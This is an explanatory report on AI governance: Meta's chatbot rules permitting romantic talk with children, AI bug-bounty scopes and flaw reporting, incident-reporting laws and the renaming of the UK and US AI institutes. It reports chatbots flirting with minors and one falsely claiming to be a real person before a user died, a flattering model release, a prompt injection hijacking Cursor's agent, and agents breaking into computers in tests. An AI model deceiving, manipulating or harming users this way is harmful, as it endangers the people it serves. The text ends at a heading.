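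The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) suggests how a legal duty can produce a form and little else. It examines American employers' response to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination without spelling out how to comply. Employers hired compliance staff and set up policies, training and complaint procedures. Managers came to see the law's aims in terms of running the business smoothly and avoiding lawsuits. Courts then increasingly accepted the procedures as evidence of compliance, often without checking whether they worked.

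The law professor Ari Waldman extended the argument to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argues that compliance staff and software suppliers turn broad duties into checklists, assessments and records, which a company can show to a regulator without protecting its users much better. If he is right, a company could have a complete assessment of its hiring model on file while the model kept rejecting capable women twice as often as capable men.

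Six of the 35 people Lee and colleagues interviewed said compliance discouraged work beyond the minimum. A lead designer told them that when she argued for more privacy protection, co-workers resisted because the product was already compliant. Bhavya Jain, a security specialist writing for ISACA, complains that privacy assessments in many organizations are "static checkboxes", but gives no figures.

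But these participants described greater burdens than mere paperwork would impose. Nineteen said that designing for privacy added engineering work. Seven described a trade-off with model performance, because developers had less data or less detailed data to use. Their privacy work was evidently changing products, at least in how they handled data. This fits better with a narrower version of Waldman's argument, in which compliance has real effects on the harms named in the rules and forms but does little about others. If so, the form's wording matters a great deal, and adding a question about error rates could achieve more than Waldman's argument suggests.

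Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan took a more favourable view of privacy officers in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), based on interviews in the United States and four European countries. They found the most influential officers in the United States and Germany, where broad legal duties and active regulators encouraged companies to treat privacy as more than a list of rules. Privacy officers may overestimate their own influence, but the finding suggests that vague laws can lead companies to do more than paperwork. It also suggests that regulators affect the result, as with Replika, which got age checks only after the Italian order.

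A shortage of money or time could make assessments equally thin without anyone reinterpreting the law. In IAPP's 2024 survey, 64% of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient. Seven of Lee and colleagues' participants said that privacy work fitted badly with career incentives, and one said that people who did it properly completed less work and were promoted more slowly. More staff would help if reviewers know how to test a hiring model but lack the time, but would help much less if the form doesn't require error rates and nobody in the office knows how to measure them.

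## Meta's chatbot rules on children, approved by legal and policy staff

A company can try to catch what one department misses by having several departments approve the same rules. Meta did this for its chatbots, and the approved rules let them flirt with children. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed the rules in two stories on 14 August 2025. Both appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

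The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Employees and contractors who built and trained Meta's AI products used it to decide which chatbot answers were acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

Under these rules, a chatbot could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, take part in romantic role play with a minor and praise a child's looks. It could not tell a child under 13 that they were sexually desirable. One sample prompt came from a user who claimed to be eight, although the products were for people aged 13 and over. The rules also let chatbots argue that one race was less intelligent than another, or give false medical advice, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

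Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages on children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. He said Meta's policies already prohibited content that sexualized children, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta left other passages unchanged, including those on false information and on romantic role play with adults, and declined to release the revised document.

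### A rulebook for finding violations

In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz said the document showed which answers to a given prompt were acceptable and which were not, sometimes with a reason. An answer could be acceptable without being good, as long as nobody needed to adjust the model because of it.

This turns a reviewer's job into deciding where a violation begins. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes one rule that allows romantic conversation with a child and another that forbids describing sexual actions to a child during role play. Reviewers who debate where romance becomes sex have already accepted that the chatbot may flirt with a child. They also judge one answer at a time, while a child may talk to the same chatbot every day for months.

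Companies need rules like these because contractors who rate large numbers of answers have to be consistent, and worked examples are easier to apply than a general instruction to treat children well. But anything the rules permit can then pass without further thought. Meta had the same problem with its fraud rules. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest, according to an internal presentation that Reuters obtained, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

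Meta had long experience policing what its users post, but a chatbot's answers come from the company itself. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the two cases raise different ethical questions and that the legal questions are still unanswered. Horwitz was confident that Meta would not let a human user talk to a child the way its chatbots could, but he thought the chatbot rules were stricter than the user rules on sexualized pictures of celebrities. Meta's lawyers are unlikely to have overlooked the risk in the looser rules on children, because sexual content involving children is one of the best-known legal dangers for any internet company.

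### What a child-development specialist would have asked

A specialist in child development would probably have first asked whether a 13-year-old, or an eight-year-old, can tell that the chatbot's affection isn't real. Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society points out that children take years to develop their judgement of what is real, in a collection of comments titled *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025). She argues that a disclaimer at the start of a conversation is not enough.

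The specialist might then have asked who starts the flirting, what the chatbot does when the child changes the subject, and whether the child starts spending less time with friends. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said Meta's guidelines encouraged dependency. Robert Mahari of Stanford suggested time spent with a companion as a likely sign of unhealthy use. Someone would have to follow children's use over weeks or months to answer such questions, which is slower and more expensive than rating single replies.

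Some of these concerns could still be written as rules. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, now works for the Rithm Project, a nonprofit that has suggested guidelines for children's chatbots. Its guidelines caution against bots that pretend to be real people, claim a special connection with the user or initiate sexualized interactions. Reuters found nothing in Meta's document that barred chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet in person.

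That gap mattered for adults too. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. Meta's chatbot persona "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. The conversation had begun with a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. A reviewer who asked whether children could tell a chatbot from a person might have caught a fault that also endangered Wongbandue.

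### The inquiries and the internal messages

Within a day, on 15 August, US Senator Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Meta to preserve its records and hand over documents for a Senate investigation. Another senator, Markey (2025), asked Meta in a letter how staff added examples to the standards, who approved them and whether red teams had access to the document. He also asked whether Meta had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users. He wrote that Meta had ignored the same question from him in 2023, and concluded that it was either hiding such research or not doing any.

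Later in August, Meta began blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, as The Decoder (2025) reported. By the end of September, its revised guidelines prohibited romantic role play with minors, as well as role play in which any user asked the chatbot to act as a minor, according to TechBriefly (2025). In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had a new version.

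That same month, internal messages from early 2024 became public in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, who accused Meta of failing to stop sexual material and propositions from reaching children on Facebook and Instagram. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), which carries Reuters' report on the filing, quotes several of them. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions with an underage persona, which he did not think was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed and said such companions sexualized minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

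Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to have accepted part of the safety staff's case. In February 2024 an employee relayed his view that companions should not have "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance. But according to notes of a meeting that month, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls to let parents switch the chatbots off, and that the managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

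Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even these messages showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. The filing cites no messages by Zuckerberg, so its accounts of his views are second-hand.

### Large payments, but little about the chatbots

In the New Mexico case, a jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for hiding the full scope of the mental-health harm its apps caused, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The additional money will pay for treatment and prevention programmes (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). Later that month, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*,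 2026).

These sums are mainly evidence about social media. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) highlights terms including daily time limits for teenagers, blocks on night-time use and muted notifications during school hours. These limits could reduce teenagers' time on any feature of the apps, but they do not determine what a chatbot may say. The settlement also ended a California trial less than ten days after it began, which probably kept some testimony and internal records out of public view. About two months later, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

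Meta's more recent chatbot changes give parents a larger role. In July 2026 the company introduced alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with Meta AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). Since October parents have also been able to see the topics their children raise, though not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). This leaves teenagers some privacy, but a list of topics may not reveal that a chatbot has been flirting or pretending to be a person.

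### Why the approvals did not stop the rules

Staff at Meta seem to have known about the harm of the romantic conversations and accepted it, rather than failing to look for it or report it. Somebody wrote sample dialogue with children, set a stricter limit for those under 13 and explained why certain answers were acceptable. Several departments then approved the document. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages, but the passages stayed in the rulebook until Reuters asked about them in August.

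The missing rule about chatbots claiming to be real is harder to classify. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or perhaps staff considered it and decided that it would spoil the role play. The document could therefore contain one harm that its approvers accepted and another that they never looked for.

Meta says the passages were a mistake. According to Horwitz's summary of its position, senior policy staff never really intended to authorize them. This is more believable for the people who approved the document than for those who drafted it. A lawyer asked to approve more than 200 pages might read only the parts on defamation and assume the policy team had checked the parts on children, while the policy team assumed the lawyers had. In that case, the number of signatures would have given everyone false confidence. But the rules on children included several examples and an age limit, so they were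 probably more than one person's slip.

Either way, the case counts against the simple claim that a company can fix its blind spots by adding departments. A defender of that claim could reply that Meta had added the wrong ones. Reuters' list of approvers does not name the child-safety team, though that team might come under public policy. Meta had also dissolved its Responsible AI unit in late 2023. Lawyers, lobbyists and engineers who work for the same product managers may also come to share those managers' view of what is acceptable, much as the executives in the 1999 study seemed to absorb their colleagues' beliefs.

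The 2024 messages weaken this reply. Meta's child-safety specialists noticed the danger of romantic chatbots, objected in writing and persuaded the chief executive on at least one point. They lost on parental controls, apparently because they could advise but not veto. (OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model in April 2025 raises a similar question about whose doubts can stop a launch.) In its proposed remedy, New Mexico addressed the specialists' lack of authority by asking for a court-appointed monitor who could investigate Meta's internal systems, receive confidential reports from employees and publish findings, according to Fortune (2026). Such a monitor could help staff whose warnings managers overrule, but would do less about a harm that no employee had noticed.

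Commercial pressure is a fairly good explanation for the overruling, since a chatbot that flirts with teenagers may well bring them back more often. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for launching digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Current and former employees said the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement, and Lee said that the best way to keep people using a product is to exploit their wish to be "seen" and "validated".

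The evidence of a financial motive is still much thinner for the chatbots than for Meta's scam advertising. According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest scam adverts, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to. Reuters published no comparable estimate for the chatbots, and Horwitz said it was unclear how digital companions would make a lot of money. The 2024 meeting notes also give a different motive, since Zuckerberg wanted to frame the subject around "choice and non-censorship". That could have been a sincere belief, a way to present a commercial decision, or both. It explains why he wanted racier conversations for adults better than it explains why the rules allowed romantic conversations with children.

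A lack of measurement is a poor excuse for approving the passages on children, because anyone who read them could see the problem. It is a better excuse for failing to notice dependency, although Markey had asked about emotional effects two years earlier.

Reuters did not report who drafted the examples, when each department approved the document or whether anyone in legal objected. The 2024 messages are mostly about product decisions, so they cannot show that their writers had seen the rulebook. A full answer to Markey's question about how staff added examples would help a great deal. If the passages on children were in the version that the lawyers and the chief ethicist approved, those staff either accepted them or failed to read them. If someone added the passages later, the approvals are very weak evidence of what any department noticed.

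## Bug bounties and incident reports: which AI flaws have somewhere to go

Meta's child-safety staff could argue with the managers who overruled them, but a user or independent researcher who finds a fault in an AI product needs a reporting channel that the company has opened to outsiders. The best-organized channels usually belong to security teams. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and others accept reports without paying.

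### How a security report becomes a fix

Suppose a researcher notices that an online service lets one customer open another customer's files. She sends the company the steps that reproduce the fault. Staff check whether it is in scope (whether the programme's rules cover that product and type of flaw), then try the steps themselves. If the fault is real, they rate its severity, often with CVSS, a standard formula that gives a score out of ten. Engineers then fix it while the researcher keeps it confidential. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes a 90-day wait as standard, and cites a group that told OpenAI privately about a flaw in ChatGPT and published only after the 90 days.

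The flaw may also get a CVE number, a public identifier in a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE manages. A full entry in the US vulnerability database names the affected product, the type of weakness and the severity, so a hospital using the software can see that it needs the update.

A flaw qualifies for the CVE catalogue only if it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot that ranks women's résumés below men's doesn't qualify, because it has leaked nothing, has not been tampered with and is still running. Even attacks on AI models fitted the system poorly at first. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVE numbers for machine-learning systems.

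AI flaws fit poorly into bug bounties and incident reports, partly because everyone expects a model to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is almost useless, while a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Most faults fall between these, and someone has to judge how many bad answers amount to a flaw. Fixing a flaw may require retraining the model, and if the company updates the model without announcing it, nobody outside can reproduce the original fault.

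### What the programme rules leave out

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023 (Pringle, *Fortune*, 2023). OpenAI's rules, as quoted in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), place problems such as misinformation "strictly out of scope" on the grounds that they are not separate faults that engineers can fix directly.

Other developers set similar limits. Google (2023) excluded harmful answers if the same information was already available online. When it opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and "alignment issues", and told people to report bad content through the feedback buttons in its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek reported that finding a way to steal sensitive data through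 the same products could earn up to $15,000.

Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 covers "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (confident false statements), and gives an email address for reporting them instead.

Separate safety bounties have changed this, but only for certain harms. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The invite-only programme Anthropic announced that month offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many topics and could help someone make, for example, chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later announced a higher maximum of $25,000, again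 for weapons-related misuse. In 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

The broadest change came on 25 March 2026, when OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers attacks in which text hijacks an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers potentially harmful actions by an agent, with or without an attacker, if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. The safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme doesn't have to start again.

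This programme still excludes jailbreaks, though occasional private campaigns accept them. Other flaws that harm users, such as bias or flattery, may qualify only case by case, if they offer a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". So the safety bounties have mostly added weapons and agents to what security teams already covered.

### The pattern across 264 companies

Piao and colleagues read the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, with data up to August 2025. Only 48 policies mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often those policies put selected flaws in or out of scope.

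| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted text that a model treats as instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies most readily accept reports of flaws that a security team would recognize without knowing anything about AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the 320 reported incidents that the researchers linked to companies in their sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The gap is very large, even allowing for the fact that the incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, which probably exaggerates the share of misinformation and misses security faults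 that companies fix quietly.

Companies may have reasons other than departmental habit for accepting reports of some flaws and excluding others. They may accept reports of model copying because a copied model costs them money, and Google's rules refer to the "sensitive intellectual property" in its models. Hallucinations may be out of scope because nobody knows how to stop them. When companies explained their exclusions, eight said the flaw had no demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected and five said they could not reproduce such faults reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a good reason to ignore a user who tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not a chatbot that feeds someone's delusion, because the harm then happens in the user's own session.

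Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Many of them are probably young firms that have not set one up yet, and a broader definition of a flaw would make no difference at these companies.

An exclusion also shows that a company knows about the type of harm, since somebody had to write the rule. The company may have accepted the harm or assigned it to another team. Eight companies in the sample, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed AI problems to a separate form or address without offering a reward. Piao and colleagues did not trace which department received those messages, and they leave that question to future research.

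Some companies accept reports of bias. The travel company Skyscanner gives researchers a sample query for testing its AI for bias, and Twitter once ran a bounty for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Companies can evidently handle such reports, at least for a narrow product with a clear task.

### The case for a narrow scope

Security staff have a good reason to turn away reports of most AI harms. If their channel accepted every rude or mistaken answer, a report of leaking customer data could wait behind thousands of complaints that nobody could reproduce or fix. Anthropic's rules already require a working demonstration of every flaw and allow staff to close theoretical reports written by AI. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, consulted security researchers about a shared reporting form, and the researchers warned that near-identical reports, each with a slightly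 different prompt, could flood it.

The security process worked for a flaw in Cursor, an AI coding assistant. A prompt injection could make Cursor's agent run code chosen by an attacker. The company patched the flaw and published a security advisory with its own identifier, so users could check whether they needed the update. Piao and colleagues point out that Cursor's disclosure policy did not mention AI flaws. This flaw didn't depend on such a mention, because running an attacker's code is a security failure whatever causes it.

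One fix is weak evidence about a whole system, and companies do not always fix technical flaws. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier team that told several companies how hidden characters could disrupt their language models. Although this was a recognizable attack, the team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track toxic or misleading content through dedicated safety reporting and usage monitoring. They do not argue that bug bounties should cover it.

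### Proposals for reporting other flaws

Cattell and colleagues would define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, and use this in place of the security definition. The developer would publish the intent and scope in a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works. For example, the developer of an image generator might promise in the card that pictures of people in a profession will match its actual demographics in the US. A user who believed the generator's pictures didn't match would submit sample prompts and outputs. The developer would check the samples and accept or reject the report, and the user could appeal to an independent panel.

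The panel is the most important part of the proposal because a company may hold the only data that could settle a dispute. A user might submit 50 biased images after discarding 500 fair ones, or a company might dismiss a sound report by citing statistics that nobody else can see. The panel could examine the company's data in confidence. After a successful report, automatic tests would check later versions of the model for the same flaw, since retraining can bring it back.

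Because the company writes the card, it would in effect decide which harms outsiders could report. A developer could promise very little and so have very few flaws, and Cattell and colleagues would also let it exclude known problems that it did not intend to fix, or could not fix, within a year. The proposal partly addresses this with a "common use" clause. If enough people used a general chatbot for emotional support, that use would come into scope even though the developer had not planned for it, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold.

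Other researchers concentrated on where reports go. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, called for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. In a follow-up, *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. They also found little sign that developers shared reports with competitors, even though one jailbreak can work on several companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends addressing this problem with coordination centres, where a company could subscribe to reports about a particular model.

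The FLARE-AI form accepts any flaw. The first questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form refers the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine the later questions and the suggested recipients, and the reporter can send one report to several recipients. Developers had asked for clear routes to their own security, privacy, safeguards and user-support teams, which suggests that reports also fail to reach the right team inside companies.

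During the consultation, academic researchers pointed out that sycophancy can look minor in one conversation but be severe across a whole population, so the form now rates severity separately for individuals and for society. A single score would probably hide the problem with an update like OpenAI's in April 2025, which made a model slightly too flattering to everyone. Such an update would score low for individuals but could score high for society.

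Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any list of flaws involves a judgement about how AI should behave, and that small developers may struggle to process the reports. A central collection of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers, so the form stores nothing by default. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, but this tested only whether people could fill in the form.

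### What the law makes companies report

Bug bounties are voluntary, but lawmakers have begun to require reports of the worst AI incidents. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of the most computationally intensive models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

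The definition has four parts. The first covers unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or their theft or alteration, but only if someone dies or gets hurt as a result. The second covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, certain unsupervised crimes or a model's escape from control. The third is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls outside a test, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

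Only the part about deception covers a near miss. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one of the amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". If an agent broke into another company's computers, as several did during security tests in 2026, the break-in would probably not qualify unless the damage was enormous, someone was hurt or the model had deceived its developer.

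California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. Google's 2023 rules and OpenAI's 2026 rules have much the same exclusion. This is reasonable for a poison recipe, because a would-be poisoner gains little from a chatbot that repeats a library book. But the exclusion fits emotional harm less well, because that danger often comes from the chatbot agreeing with the user, however ordinary the information.

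New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In the version the governor signed in December 2025, the deadline also applied when a company reasonably believed that an incident had occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, explains that legislators then rewrote the law in 2026 and aligned some key definitions with California's. New York will therefore probably receive incident reports sooner than California, but not about many more kinds of incidents.

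The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a much wider definition. A "serious incident" is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition also includes breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, so one wrongly rejected job applicant could in principle be enough. However, Article 73 applies the duty to report to high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and a separate article applies a similar duty to the most powerful general-purpose models, so a small company's companion chatbot could fall outside both.

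### Where four flaws would go

Suppose a large developer's AI assistant has four faults. It shows one user another user's saved conversations. It ranks identical CVs lower when the applicant has a foreign name. It tells a man he is right to think his neighbours are sending him signals with their lights. And it buys a ticket when a user asks it to compare flights.

The table applies each set of rules to these faults. The answers under the AI Act assume that one of its reporting duties covers the assistant.

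| Flaw | OpenAI's bounties | Anthropic's bug bounty | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | Yes, security bounty | Yes | No | Possibly, as a breach of data-protection rights |
| Discriminatory ranking | Doubtful, case by case | No, email instead | No | Probably, if it breaks equality law |
| Encouragement of a delusion | Doubtful, case by case | No, email instead | Probably not, even if the user dies | Yes, if it seriously harms his health |
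| Unauthorized purchase | Yes, safety bounty, if the harm is material | Unclear | No | Probably not |

It is clear where to report the data leak, and under the GDPR the company would usually also have to tell a regulator within 72 hours. The purchase is less clear. OpenAI's safety bounty has a category for it, while Anthropic's policy would probably cover a fault in the software that checks permissions but not a model that misjudged what the user wanted.

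A researcher would need many pairs of CVs to report the discriminatory ranking, because one odd result could be chance. Even then, the developer might not be able to identify the "discrete" fix that OpenAI's rules require. The delusion is even harder to report. The man thinks the assistant is right, so the report would have to come from a relative or a doctor, who may not have access to the conversation. The delusion may also have taken weeks to develop, so it would be very hard to reproduce on request.

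California would let the relative file a report, but the form must include why the event counts as a critical safety incident. The California Legislature also requires the emergency office to review developers' reports, but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. The result in New York would probably be similar.

FLARE-AI would accept all four reports and could send the one about the delusion to the developer and an incident database. Whether anyone then acted on it would depend on who received it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a bug-bounty submission within three business days, but its policy sets no deadline for answering the safety emails.

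## The renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute and the dispute over safety and security

Governments also employ people to test AI models, and ministers decide which harms the testers look for. Britain set up the first government body for this, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming it the AI Security Institute.

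*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the speech, announced the new name and a criminal-misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as making child sexual abuse images with AI. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national cyber security agency, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

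These statements are hard to reconcile. An instruction to leave out bias would change the institute's work if it had been studying bias, and would have little effect otherwise. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

### Had security always been the priority?

The institute's original plans included testing for bias. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four areas for early tests: abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. Effects on society included psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, damage to democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. At the launch,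 the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised work on all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

The founding paper also used "AI security" only to mean protecting AI systems from attackers, whereas Kyle meant protecting the public from criminal and hostile uses of AI.

Staff did test for bias, which was part of the remit. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described an early experiment on career advice. Staff invented teenagers with various interests and personalities, then changed their sex or their parents' jobs. A language model played the teenager's friend and recommended a career. When a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended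 diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. Staff chose career advice because a biased answer could plausibly affect what someone later earned.

The institute's later work provided better evidence for Kyle's account. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* summarised its first technical results in May 2024, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behaviour. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted at the time that the results did not cover bias or misinformation. The advisory board already included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. By November 2024, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, staff had tested 16 models and also had a set of tests for effects on society.

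Bias was therefore part of the institute's remit but a small part of its published work. Kyle described the institute's main effort fairly, but by saying "always" he left out the founding promise and the career-advice experiment. A Conservative government had made that promise, and Kyle's Labour government was entitled to drop it. Describing the new name as more accurate made it easier to avoid defending a change of policy.

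### The US institute becomes CAISI

The United States dropped the word "safety" less than four months later. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain within NIST, the federal standards agency. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center would also compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for hidden backdoors in foreign models.

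The word "demonstrable" could lead people to overlook slow harms, such as a chatbot gradually isolating its users, because somebody has to fund research before those harms can be demonstrated.

Lutnick also gave CAISI commercial duties that Kyle had not given the British institute. CAISI became industry's main government contact for testing, and its tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Staff who defend an industry against foreign regulation may find it awkward to publish bad results about its products.

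Observers disagreed over how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a sign of a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the core mission was continuing under a new name. Both could be right, since the centre kept its tests for weapons and hacking but also began promoting American AI. The British and American testers still work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

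### The case for a narrower remit

The best argument for Kyle's decision is that only a government can do some of the institute's work. Anyone can test a chatbot for discrimination by giving it enough CVs, but judging whether its answer would help someone make a biological weapon requires secret knowledge. The founding paper gave this as a reason for having a state institute, and said the institute should concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or would not do. Researchers assigned to work on bias are unavailable for the tests that only a government can run.

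Kyle (2025) made a fuller case in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He said his department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, or ways to check that organizations adopt AI responsibly. On this account, the government had divided the work sensibly and abandoned none of it.

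The argument is strong on expertise but weaker on access to models. The AI Security Institute receives leading models before their release, has more than 100 technical staff and spends £66 million a year. Kyle did not mention early access for the fairness programme. Without it, a university can only find out after launch that a new model gives worse advice to poorer teenagers, when millions of people may already be using it.

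The division of work also depended on Kyle's former department, which the government has since scrapped. In July 2026 the government announced that it would redistribute the department's functions and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office too. Work on bias may well have survived the move, but readers can no longer tell who is responsible for it from Kyle's assurance that "my department" was dealing with it.

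### What the critics feared

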